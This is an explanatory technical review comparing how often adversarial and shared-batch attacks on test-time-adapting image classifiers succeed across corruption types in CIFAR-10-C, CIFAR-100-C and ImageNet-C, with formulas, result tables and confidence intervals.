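# Why attacks succeed more often on some kinds of image corruption than on others: contrast, noise, JPEG compression and brightness

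## Corrupted images, attacks and models that adapt in use

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one category, such as "dog" or "truck", from a fixed list. In use, it often receives pictures of lower quality than those it was trained on, such as grainy pictures taken in poor light, washed-out pictures, or pictures that a website has compressed to save space. Researchers call this kind of non-malicious degradation a corruption. An attacker may also alter pictures, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier return a wrong answer.

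*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) and *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) measured how often attacks succeed on corrupted images when classifiers keep adapting to incoming images. Success rates were usually lowest on brightened images and high on low-contrast ones, while those for noise and JPEG compression varied by dataset and attack. Judging the explanations for this pattern requires knowing exactly what each corruption does to a pixel, what the attacker may change, and which image's misclassification counts as a success.

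### Three collections of corrupted pictures

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and a smaller companion, CIFAR-10-C. Both consist of corrupted versions of photographs from standard test sets for classifiers. CIFAR-10-C uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes. ImageNet-C uses the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes and which classifiers commonly receive at 224 by 224 pixels. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a third collection, CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same corruptions to small images from 100 classes.

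The 15 types of corruption fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severity levels, with 5 the most severe, for a total of 75 conditions. The underlying photographs are the same in every condition. According to the data record *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each file starts with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with them at severity 5, and a single list of labels applies to all the files.

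Each corruption has its own severity scale, so severity 3 of one may not be as hard as severity 3 of another. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that fog often hides an object more than added brightness does, so they divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network, before averaging over corruption types. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) used measures of similarity between clean and corrupted images to tune six new corruptions to the benchmark's scale, but at severity 5 the new ones were still often harsher than the old.

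Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C's images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its "Gaussian noise" images have also been mildly compressed. This matters for any comparison of noise with JPEG compression.

### What four of the corruptions do to a pixel

The formulas and settings below come from YAMLE, a machine-learning software package that includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's released code. Pixel values run from 0 (none of a colour) to 1 (full intensity) in each of the red, green and blue channels.

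Contrast pulls every pixel toward the image's mean. If m is the mean of a colour channel over the whole picture, a pixel value x becomes

x′ = m + c(x − m),

with a factor c below 1. Take a mean of 0.5 and c = 0.4: pixels at 0.2 and 0.8 move to 0.38 and 0.62. The new value always lies between the old one and the mean, so no pixel can leave the permitted range.

Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel, x′ = x + n. The program draws n separately for each pixel and channel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, then clips the result by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With s = 0.08, about two thirds of the draws lie within 0.08 of zero, which is roughly 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

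JPEG compression works on small squares instead of single pixels. The encoder separates the picture into one component for lightness and two for colour, cuts each into blocks of 8 by 8 values, and rewrites every block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to the finest chequering. The loss comes in the rounding: the encoder divides a coefficient F by a step size q and keeps only the nearest whole number, so that the decoder recovers

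F′ = q · round(F/q).

With a step of 16, a coefficient of 37 becomes 32, and a coefficient of 7 becomes 0. A lower quality setting uses larger steps, so more coefficients become 0.

The brightness corruption converts each pixel from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value (HSV), where value is the largest of the three colour channels. It adds a constant b to the value, clips the result at 1 and converts back. Since hue and saturation stay fixed, the other two channels grow in proportion. With b = 0.2, a reddish pixel (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) becomes (0.8, 0.4, 0.4). A grey pixel gains b in all three channels, and a pixel already near full intensity gains less because of the clipping.

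| Corruption | Setting | CIFAR, severity 1 to 5 | ImageNet, severity 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | factor c | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation s | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| JPEG compression | quality | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |
| Brightness | constant b | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |

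The ImageNet settings are much harsher than the CIFAR ones. ImageNet's mildest contrast and noise levels equal severity 3 on CIFAR, and its mildest JPEG setting, quality 25, is below the lowest quality used on CIFAR. But the same setting would not be equally difficult on both datasets, because a larger image can lose more detail and still be recognizable. An ImageNet image at its usual size has 784 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, while a CIFAR image has 16.

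### Direct attacks and how to count their successes

In a direct attack, the attacker alters the same image they want misclassified. The altered image is x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is a small change to each pixel. The attacker looks for the δ that most increases the classifier's error. The standard method is to compute how changing each pixel would affect the error, change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeat.

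A perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far an attack may move each pixel value in either direction. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The Gaussian noise at CIFAR severity 3 typically moves pixels further than this. The attack can do more damage with smaller changes because they fit the particular classifier, whereas the noise is random. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average performance over degradations that take no account of the classifier, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance within a small budget.

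The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker obtains the wanted prediction, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts were counted. Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 corrupted images right, and an attacker who accepts any wrong answer makes it misclassify 35 of those 70. The success rate is 50% if only the images the classifier had right are counted. It rises to 65% if every wrong answer across all 100 images counts as a success, although 30 of those 65 errors were present before the attack. This second method makes the classifier look more vulnerable under any corruption that lowers its accuracy, even when the attack adds no errors.

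This affects targeted attacks less, because they succeed only if the classifier outputs one chosen wrong label, which it seldom does by accident. Nguyen and Nguyen found that, without an attack, their chosen label came up on 2.8% to 3.6% of the relevant images in CIFAR-10-C, under 1% in CIFAR-100-C and at most about 0.1% in ImageNet-C.

The same corruption can also help or hinder an attacker depending on whether it comes before or after the attack. An attacker who edits a picture after its corruption submits C(x) + δ, where C is the corruption, and the whole of δ reaches the classifier. If the attacker edits a clean picture that is then corrupted, say by a website that compresses uploads, the classifier receives C(x + δ), and the corruption acts on the attack as well. When the changes in δ average to zero over the picture, a contrast factor of c shrinks them to cδ, by the formula above, so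 a factor of 0.4 reduces an eight-level attack to 3.2 levels. In the two studies of adapting models, the attacker alters the picture last, just before submitting it.

### Models that adapt to what they receive

An ordinary classifier stops changing once its training ends. Test-time adaptation updates it during use, usually on one batch of incoming unlabelled images at a time, to recover some of the accuracy lost to corruption.

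Most methods of this kind work through batch normalisation, a layer that occurs many times over in common image networks. Inside a network, each layer turns a picture into a large set of numbers, or features, that register things like edges and textures. Batch normalisation puts each feature on a standard scale:

z = (h − μ)/σ,

where h is the feature's incoming value, μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. (In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and a learned scale and shift follow.) An ordinary classifier in use takes μ and σ from its training data and holds them fixed. The simplest form of test-time adaptation replaces them with batch statistics, the mean and spread of the same feature over the current batch. If a corruption raises some feature by the same amount in every picture, the batch mean rises with it, and the subtraction cancels the shift.

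The drawback is that an image's result now depends on the other images in its batch. Suppose a feature has the values 2, 2, 6 and 6 in a batch of four images. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the third image gets z = (6 − 4)/2 = 1. If someone replaces the fourth image with one whose value is 18, the mean becomes 7 and the standard deviation about 6.56, so the third image gets z = (6 − 7)/6.56, or about −0.15. The third image is unchanged, but its feature has gone from clearly above average to slightly below. If the layer had kept using μ = 4 and σ = 2 from training, the value would have stayed at 1. Real batches are larger, often 200 images, so each image has less influence.

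Other methods add a second step. TENT, which appears in both attack studies, also adjusts the learned scale and shift to lower the entropy of the predictions, so that the classifier spreads its probability over fewer classes. Others treat the classifier's guesses as provisional labels, or filter out unreliable images before updating anything.

Adapting a model in use can considerably improve its accuracy on corrupted images. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran one network over all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C in batches of 200. They measured benign accuracy, the accuracy on corrupted images when nobody attacks. At severity 5, the fixed network reached 56.5%, the same network with batch statistics 79.6%, and TENT 81.4%. Averaged over all conditions, batch statistics alone raised accuracy by 12.2 points and TENT by 13.3, so most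 of the gain comes from the step that makes each image's prediction depend on the other images in its batch.

The gain from adaptation was at least 26 points on the noise types and about 5 on the weather types, which include brightness. Adaptation made results slightly worse on six or seven of the 75 conditions, including brightness at severities 1 to 3 and contrast at severity 1, where the fixed network was already at or above 90% and had little room to improve.

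### Attacks through a shared batch

Adaptation gives an attacker a second way to cause errors. In a shared-batch attack, the attacker submits altered pictures to a service that processes them together with other people's, causing the model to misclassify someone else's picture. Any perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can alter their own submissions.

Wu and colleagues left the victim's image unchanged. Their attacker could read the model's parameters and the other images in the batch of 200. For the breakdown by corruption, the attacker controlled 20 of the 200 images on the CIFAR datasets and 5 on ImageNet-C. In the main tests, the attacker's images could have any valid pixel values, but on ImageNet-C five images with a perturbation budget of 32/255 worked about as well as five unrestricted ones.

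The attacker in Nguyen and Nguyen's study knew less but controlled more pictures. The attacker had a copy of the original model, but could not see other users' images or learn which adaptation method the service ran. The attacker supplied half of each batch of 200 images, with a budget of 16/255. In this study, the victims' pictures carry a trigger, which is either a patch pattern in the four corners or a faint wave across the whole image. The attack is meant to make the model get only these pictures wrong, so that the service looks normal to everyone else. Success rates are low without an attack, so the trigger has little effect by itself.

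The two success rates measure different things. Nguyen and Nguyen report the share of marked victim images that received the attacker's label. Wu and colleagues picked one victim image and one wrong label at random in each batch, and report the share of batches in which the victim received that label. Their main tests used corruptions at severity 3, with 750 such trials on each CIFAR dataset and 375 on ImageNet-C. With 15 corruptions, that is 50 trials per corruption on each CIFAR dataset and 25 on ImageNet-C, so a single trial changes the rate for that corruption by two percentage points on CIFAR and four on ImageNet-C.

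## Measured attack success for each corruption type

Wu and colleagues, like Nguyen and Nguyen, report attack success for each of the 15 corruption types. Their results agree more on where attacks succeed least, usually brightness, than on where they succeed most, which varies with the dataset, the adaptation method and the trigger.

### The 2023 attack on a single victim

Wu and colleagues used a 26-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, for the CIFAR datasets and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet-C. They attacked six adaptation methods: batch statistics alone, TENT, and four that train on pseudo-labels, which are labels taken from the model's own predictions. Hard pseudo-labelling uses the most likely class as the label, and soft pseudo-labelling uses the full set of class probabilities. Robust pseudo-labelling uses an error measure less affected by wrong labels, and conjugate pseudo-labelling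 derives its labels from the error measure used in the original training.

The attacker built the malicious images in 500 small steps, each of which pushed the victim's prediction towards the chosen wrong label. The attacker's calculation accounted for the batch statistics but left out the second step that five of the methods add. The attack is therefore best suited to the method that uses only batch statistics, and its average success is highest against that method. The table gives that method's results at severity 3.

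| Dataset and number of attack images | Brightness | JPEG compression | Gaussian noise | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 5 of 200 | 48% (30–67) | 72% (52–86) | 92% (75–98) | 96% (80–99) |
| CIFAR-10-C, 20 of 200 | 38% (26–52) | 60% (46–72) | 68% (54–79) | 62% (48–74) |
| CIFAR-100-C, 20 of 200 | 86% (74–93) | 92% (81–97) | 100% (93–100) | 96% (87–99) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which follow from the published rates and the number of trials.

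On ImageNet-C, the attacker succeeded in 12 of 25 trials (48%) on brightened images and 24 of 25 (96%) on low-contrast ones. Only defocus blur had a higher success rate than contrast, at 100%. Elastic distortion and pixelation were closest to brightness, at 56% each. The order was different on CIFAR-10-C, where impulse noise had the highest rate, at 76%, and all three noise types had higher rates than contrast. On CIFAR-100-C, the attack succeeded in 94% of all trials, so the rates could not differ much between corruption types.

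The gaps also depend on how many images the attacker controls. When Wu and colleagues raised the number from five to ten on ImageNet-C, average success against batch statistics rose from 80.8% to 99.5%, or 373 of 375 trials. Even if both failures were on brightened images, the attack would still have succeeded in 23 of the 25 brightness trials, or 92%. Brightness therefore makes this attack harder with five images but offers almost no protection against ten.

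### Which gaps could be chance

With 25 or 50 trials per corruption, luck alone can move a rate a long way. The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula. For a success rate p in n trials, the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For brightness on ImageNet-C, p = 0.48 and n = 25 give a range from 30% to 67%. An attack that works one time in three and one that works almost two times in three would both fit this result.

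Overlapping intervals do not show whether two rates differ, so each gap needs its own interval, which Newcombe's method computes from the two Wilson intervals. On ImageNet-C, the attack success rate is 48 points higher for contrast than for brightness (interval 24 to 66), and 44 points higher for Gaussian noise than for brightness (19 to 63). Both gaps are too large to attribute to chance. The rate for JPEG compression is 24 points higher than for brightness, but the interval runs from −3 to 47, so these trials do not establish a difference. The success counts for contrast and Gaussian noise differ by one trial.

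The gaps on the CIFAR datasets are less certain. On CIFAR-10-C, attack success is higher than for brightness by 30 points for Gaussian noise (interval 10 to 47), 24 for contrast (4 to 41) and 22 for JPEG compression (2 to 39). On CIFAR-100-C, only the gap between Gaussian noise and brightness, 14 points (4 to 26), has an interval that excludes zero.

Intervals that barely exclude zero are weak evidence of a difference here, because the 15 corruption types form 105 pairs, and about five of those pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level even if all 15 types had the same true rate. One borderline case is ImageNet-C, where the attack success rate was 24 points higher for contrast than for JPEG compression, with an interval from 3 to 44. Pooling the six adaptation methods does not solve the problem, because they all ran on the same pictures and faced attacks built in the same way, so their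 results provide less information than results from six separate sets of pictures would.

### Exceptions under other adaptation methods

Wu and colleagues describe predictions on brightened images as the hardest to attack and attribute this to the model's high accuracy on them. In their results, averaged over the six methods, brightness has the lowest attack success rate on two of the three datasets, ImageNet-C (43%) and CIFAR-10-C (39%). On CIFAR-100-C, the rate is lower for zoom blur (70%) than for brightness (74%).

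Across three datasets and six methods, brightness has the lowest attack success rate, or ties for lowest, in 11 of the 18 combinations. Five of the seven exceptions are on CIFAR-100-C, where zoom blur falls below brightness under every method except plain batch statistics. Under hard pseudo-labelling on that dataset, defocus blur, motion blur, frosted glass blur and snow also fall below brightness. The other two exceptions are defocus blur on CIFAR-10-C under hard pseudo-labelling (38% against 40% for brightness) and pixelation on ImageNet-C under conjugate pseudo-labelling (36% against 40%), each a difference of a single trial.

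The adaptation method matters more for noise than for contrast. These are the ImageNet-C rates under all six methods:

| Adaptation method | Brightness | JPEG compression | Gaussian noise | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics alone | 48% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| TENT | 48% | 64% | 92% | 96% |
| Hard pseudo-labels | 44% | 52% | 72% | 88% |
| Soft pseudo-labels | 40% | 56% | 56% | 84% |
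| Robust pseudo-labels | 40% | 56% | 64% | 88% |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 40% | 56% | 52% | 80% |

Attack success on contrast is at least 40 points higher than on brightness in every row, and the interval for the smallest gap has a lower end of about 13 points. Gaussian noise is 44 points above brightness in the first row but only 12 points above it in the last, a gap too small to distinguish from zero with 25 trials. Under conjugate pseudo-labels, Gaussian noise falls slightly below JPEG compression, so the order of these two in the first row does not hold for every adapting model.

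### The 2026 attack on marked victims

Nguyen and Nguyen tested TENT, robust pseudo-labelling, EATA, SAR and DeYO. EATA updates the model only on images that give confident and stable predictions. SAR looks for parameter values at which small changes hardly affect the error. DeYO is another method based on entropy. They used a 32-layer ResNet for the CIFAR datasets and a 50-layer one for ImageNet-C.

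The attacker in this study prepares the malicious images in advance, using a copy of the original model. In each of 500 rounds, the attacker randomly divides their own pictures into three groups. One group stands in for the victims and receives the trigger, another carries the attack, and the last stands in for other users' pictures. The attacker adjusts the attack so that the model gives the first group the chosen label, while its predictions for the last group stay close to normal.

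Nguyen and Nguyen randomly chose 5% of the images as marked victims. Their CIFAR results cover all five severity levels, and their ImageNet-C results cover severity 3 only. The table shows their figures averaged over the five adaptation methods.

| Dataset and trigger | Brightness | Contrast | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | Highest of the other 11 | Lowest of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
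| CIFAR-10-C, wave | 79.5% | 97.6% | 92.2% | 92.0% | Frosted glass blur, 96.5% | Snow, 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C, patch | 67.1% | 87.0% | 84.7% | 93.1% | Frosted glass blur, 92.1% | Frost, 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C, wave | 50.7% | 83.6% | 83.3% | 79.6% | Impulse noise, 82.1% | Pixelation, 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C, patch | 72.6% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 96.0% | Frosted glass blur, 97.2% | Frost, 85.9% |
| ImageNet-C, wave | 84.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 91.5% | Defocus and frosted glass blur, 100% | Elastic distortion, 90.9% |
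| ImageNet-C, patch | 69.8% | 93.8% | 98.3% | 81.2% | Frosted glass blur, 100% | Pixelation, 78.4% |

Attack success is lowest for brightness in every row and in each of the 30 combinations of dataset, trigger and adaptation method used to compute these averages. The gap to the next-lowest corruption is between 7 and 13 points. This result is much more consistent than the 2023 one, and it comes from a different attack with a different measure of success.

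### Does the authors' summary fit their figures?

In their summary of these results, Nguyen and Nguyen name contrast, frosted glass blur, Gaussian noise, shot noise and JPEG compression as stronger corruptions that generally lead to higher success. They place brightness consistently among the least vulnerable types. The second statement is, if anything, too cautious. The first holds for some of the five types much better than for others, as their positions among the 15 corruptions show (1 is the highest success rate):

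| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, wave / patch | CIFAR-100-C, wave / patch | ImageNet-C, wave / patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass blur | 2 / 2 | 5 / 1 | 1 (tied) / 1 |
| Contrast | 1 / 7 | 1 / 8 | 4 / 8 |
| Gaussian noise | 8 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 6 / 5 |
| Shot noise | 13 / 12 | 7 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| JPEG compression | 9 / 1 | 6 / 2 | 13 / 13 |

Only frosted glass blur is near the top in every ranking. JPEG compression is third from the bottom on ImageNet-C with both triggers. Shot noise is third from the bottom on CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger and fourth from the bottom with the patch. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though. With the wave trigger on CIFAR-10-C, the types ranked 8 to 14 are within three points of each other.

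When the trigger changes from a wave to a patch, contrast falls four to seven places in the ranking by attack success on all three datasets, possibly because a faint wave stands out more on a low-contrast picture. JPEG compression rises on the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10-C it goes from ninth place to first, and it is first under each of the five adaptation methods. Its success rate there hardly changes (92.0% with the wave, 93.1% with the patch), and it reaches the top mainly because success on most other corruptions is lower with the patch.

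The adaptation method can also change which corruption type has the higher attack success rate. With the patch trigger on CIFAR-10-C, success under TENT is about eight points higher for contrast (85.2%) than for Gaussian noise (77.3%). Under SAR, it is about six points lower for contrast (90.8%) than for Gaussian noise (96.6%).

Nguyen and Nguyen give no intervals or image counts for these percentages, but the ImageNet-C figures suggest likely counts. Under TENT, the two brightness rates, 84.02% and 72.19%, match 142 and 122 successes out of 169. The JPEG rates, 93.38% and 83.09%, match 127 and 113 out of 136. If these counts are right, attacks with the wave trigger succeed 9 percentage points more often on JPEG compression than on brightness (interval 2 to 16). The evidence for this gap is therefore better than in the 2023 study, but still modest.

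The implied totals vary with the corruption type and, somewhat, with the adaptation method. Under TENT they are about 100 for Gaussian noise, 136 for JPEG compression, 148 for contrast and 169 for brightness. This may be because the study counted only victims that the model classified correctly before the attack, since the model gets fewer noisy images right. The paper does not state such a rule, so this is a guess. If it is correct, the success rates for different corruptions describe somewhat different sets of photographs.

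### How far the two studies agree

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Here it compares the 2023 ordering, averaged over six adaptation methods, with the 2026 orderings, averaged over five.

| Dataset | 2023 study against 2026 wave trigger | 2023 study against 2026 patch trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.73 | 0.44 |
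| ImageNet-C | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Both studies used a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet-C at severity 3. In both, attacks succeed least often on brightness, pixelation, elastic distortion and JPEG compression, regardless of the attack or trigger. The studies agree less on which types have the highest success rates. Shot noise, for example, ranks tenth in the 2023 study and third in the 2026 study.

On CIFAR-10-C, the two orderings have almost nothing in common except that brightness comes last in both. Attacks on images with shot noise have the highest average success rate in the 2023 study and one of the lowest in the 2026 study. This could be because the 2026 figures average over five severity levels, or because the networks and the attackers' targets differ. The small number of trials in 2023 also makes that study's ranking less reliable. These two studies alone are not enough to separate the causes.

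### Missing comparisons

Other research on attacks against adapting models is of little help in ranking the corruption types. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests several attacks at severity 5, but its main results are averages over the corruption types. It also defines success rate differently, as the share of other users' images that the model gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway. On CIFAR-10-C, the strongest attack raised this share from 19.7% to 73.9% under TENT. Under CoTTA, which averages the model's parameters over time, the share started at 16.5% and no attack raised it above 18.3%.

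Nguyen and Nguyen reran the attack by Su and colleagues and another by Rifat and colleagues, and tested their own attack against a defence by Park and colleagues that uses medians in place of batch means. They report these results only as averages over corruptions, so it is unclear whether the success rate for brightness would also be low with the other two attacks or with the defence in place.

Wu and colleagues ran two smaller experiments on single corruption types. In the first, the attacker disguised 20 malicious images as snowy or foggy pictures and placed them among images with the same corruption. Against batch statistics, the attack succeeded in 64% of trials on snow and 84% on fog. Success was also lower on snow than on fog with five undisguised images (72% and 88%). In the second experiment, the attacker could not see the other users' images and used training pictures with similar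 noise instead. Success on Gaussian noise fell from 92% to 64% with five malicious images but stayed at 100% with ten. Wu and colleagues did not repeat this test on other corruptions, so it does not show whether the ranking would be the same for an attacker with less information.

Neither study attacked a batch of uncorrupted images. Even Nguyen and Nguyen's "no attack" baseline uses corrupted images, with a trigger but no malicious images beside them. The figures therefore show that attackers do better on low-contrast images than on brightened ones, but not how either compares with uncorrupted images. Brightening might make an attack harder than it is on an uncorrupted image, or make it easier but by less than the other corruptions do. Mildly brightened images would come close to an uncorrupted baseline, since severity 1 on CIFAR adds only 0.05 to a pixel's value. Both studies find that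 average success rises with severity, but neither gives success rates for each corruption at each severity level.

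## Whether the harder corruptions are simply stronger

Attacks may succeed more often on low-contrast images than on brightened ones simply because severity 3 contrast does more damage than severity 3 brightness. Nguyen and Nguyen lean towards this explanation when they speak of stronger corruptions, as do Wu and colleagues when they point to the model's accuracy. Whether this explains the pattern depends on how strength is measured, because a corruption can be strong by one measure and weak by another.

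### Measures of strength

The size of the pixel change is a poor guide to how hard a corruption is for classifiers. At severity 3 on ImageNet, the brightness corruption adds 0.3 to a grey pixel, unless the result is clipped. Contrast, with a factor of 0.2, moves every pixel four fifths of the way to the mean, which is a typical change of 0.2 in a picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Gaussian noise typically changes a pixel by 0.18. Brightness changes pixels the most of the three, but classifiers handle it best.

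Benign accuracy is a better measure of damage, but it depends on whether the model adapts. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DeYO, gives the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet for each corruption at severity 3. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) gives comparable figures for severity 5.

| ImageNet-C | Severity 3, no adaptation | Severity 3, TENT | Severity 5, TENT |
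|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 69.6% | 72.1% | 67.3% |
| JPEG compression | 59.3% | 65.9% | 52.3% |
| Contrast | 46.0% | 67.1% | 26.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 27.6% | 54.8% | 28.7% |

Without adaptation, contrast lowers the model's accuracy far more than JPEG compression does. With TENT, contrast is slightly easier than JPEG compression at severity 3, but it is the hardest of all 15 corruption types at severity 5. Going from severity 3 to 5 lowers accuracy by about 5 points on brightness and 40 on contrast. So neither the severity levels nor the steps between them are comparable across corruption types.

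The dataset also matters. On CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha measured about 88% accuracy with TENT on contrast at severity 5, compared with 74% on Gaussian noise. The CIFAR version of severity 5 contrast is milder.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured strength inside the network. For each feature, they compared the mean and standard deviation on clean images (μₛ and σₛ) with those on corrupted images (μₜ and σₜ). For a single feature, the squared distance is

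D² = [(μₜ − μₛ)² + (σₜ − σₛ)²] / σₛ².

The average distance over the network's layers correlated with the error rate, both with and without adaptation. But the relationship differed between groups of corruptions, so even this measure does not put them all on one scale. In lines fitted to the results from an adapted network, one extra unit of distance was associated with about 43 more points of error for blur but only 18 for noise.

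An attacker has to overcome the margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's prediction changes. For a direct attack, this distance is measured in pixel values. In a shared-batch attack, the victim's image stays the same, so the equivalent is how far the batch statistics have to move before the victim's prediction changes. In both cases, a convenient stand-in for the margin is the lead, which is the network's score for the class it predicts minus its highest score for any other class. A large lead normally means a confident prediction.

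### The accuracy explanation, premise by premise

Wu and colleagues say that models classify brightened images most accurately, and that attacks succeed more often as corruption becomes more severe because the model becomes less confident. The combined argument is that lower accuracy goes with less confident predictions, which are easier to change.

The claim about brightness is well supported. In the figures from Lee and colleagues, accuracy is higher on brightness than on any of the other 14 types, both before and after adaptation. Brightness was also the easiest type for AlexNet, a much older network without adaptation. Schneider and colleagues list AlexNet's error rates as 56% on brightness, 61% on JPEG compression, 85% on contrast and 89% on Gaussian noise.

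The link between accuracy and confidence is plausible but has much less direct evidence. The severity graphs in Wu and colleagues' study plot accuracy and attack success, not confidence. Guha Majumdar and Saha list the lack of confidence and margin records for individual images as a limitation of their study. Accuracy can also stay the same while confidence falls. If a corruption halved all of a network's class scores, its predictions would not change, but each predicted class's lead over the others would be half as large.

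The step from confidence to attack success can be written out. Let L be the correct class's score minus the highest score for any other class, so that accuracy is the share of images with L above 0. Suppose an attack can reduce L by an amount t. Among images that the model had right, the attack then succeeds on a share of

P(0 < L ≤ t) / P(L > 0).

(For a targeted attack, L compares the correct class with the attacker's label instead, and that label must also score higher than every other class.) Accuracy determines only the denominator of the success rate, which is the number of images the model gets right. Say the model gets 70 of 100 images right under each of two corruptions. If 14 of the 70 have a lead of t or less under one corruption and 56 do under the other, the attack succeeds on 20% of them under the first and 80% under the second.

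The amount t can also differ between corruptions. The same malicious images might shift the scores of a low-contrast batch further than those of a brightened one. The accuracy explanation leaves this out because it covers only how easily the victim's prediction changes.

### Evidence from severity and from adaptation methods

The best support for the explanation comes from raising the severity. Nguyen and Nguyen report average success at all five levels for the two CIFAR datasets, with two triggers and five adaptation methods. Success rises at every step in all 20 combinations, though by very different amounts. With TENT, the rates are:

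| Dataset and trigger | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, wave | 87.3% | 89.7% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C, patch | 72.1% | 79.4% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C, wave | 55.4% | 67.7% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C, patch | 82.3% | 88.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy falls as corruption becomes more severe. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests on CIFAR-10-C, TENT's average accuracy fell from 90.9% at severity 1 to 81.4% at severity 5. Wu and colleagues found that attack success rose with severity on all three datasets, while accuracy on ImageNet-C fell by nearly 30 points from the mildest level to the harshest.

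This shows that accuracy and attack success are related, but not that one causes the other. Higher severity also means larger random pixel changes, flatter contrast or coarser JPEG rounding, and any of these could help the attacker in its own way. The averages also cover all 15 types, so they do not show whether brightness at severity 5 is as easy to attack as contrast at a milder severity with the same accuracy.

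A similar pattern appears across adaptation methods. On ImageNet-C, the six methods in Wu and colleagues' study range in benign accuracy from about 52% with batch statistics alone to 58% with conjugate pseudo-labels. The attack success rate with five malicious images falls from 81% to 58% in exactly the reverse order. An obvious alternative cause is the second adaptation step, which the attacker's calculation left out. This step improves accuracy and also moves the model away from the one the attacker planned for. On CIFAR-10-C, hard pseudo-labels gave slightly lower accuracy than batch statistics alone (89.0% against 89.3%), yet attack success was also lower (48% against 55%).

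### Does accuracy predict the ranking?

If the explanation is right, attacks should succeed more often on corruptions with lower accuracy, and the rank correlation between accuracy and attack success should be close to −1, the value for exactly opposite rankings. The table compares Lee and colleagues' accuracy measurements for the 15 corruption types with attack success under TENT in the two attack studies. All figures are for 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet-C at severity 3.

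| Attack | Correlation with accuracy before adaptation | Correlation with accuracy after TENT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, single victim | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| 2026, wave trigger | −0.73 | −0.78 |
| 2026, patch trigger | −0.85 | −0.93 |

Accuracy predicts the 2026 results well, and the patch results very well. Accuracy after adaptation predicts slightly better than accuracy before it, which makes sense because the attacks face the adapted model. The link with the 2023 results is weaker. With 15 types, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.52 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and neither 2023 correlation is that strong. This is partly because each 2023 rate comes from only 25 trials. The accuracies also come from different experiments, where the average under TENT was 59.2%, compared with 54.6% in Wu and colleagues' own.

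Contrast fits worst. Leaving it out strengthens the 2023 correlation with adapted accuracy from −0.48 to −0.63. Three other types have almost the same accuracy as contrast under TENT, so they make a rough matched comparison:

| Corruption | Accuracy before adaptation | Accuracy after TENT | Success, 2023 | Success, 2026 wave | Success, 2026 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46.2% | 67.5% | 52% | 92.8% | 80.9% |
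| Contrast | 46.0% | 67.1% | 96% | 100% | 94.6% |
| JPEG compression | 59.3% | 65.9% | 64% | 93.4% | 83.1% |
| Fog | 46.7% | 65.8% | 84% | 97.9% | 85.2% |

Accuracy after TENT varies by less than two points across these four types, but the 2023 attack success rate ranges from 52% to 96%. Contrast has the highest success rate in all three attack columns. Its 2023 rate is 32 points higher than JPEG compression's, with a 95% interval of 10 to 52 points.

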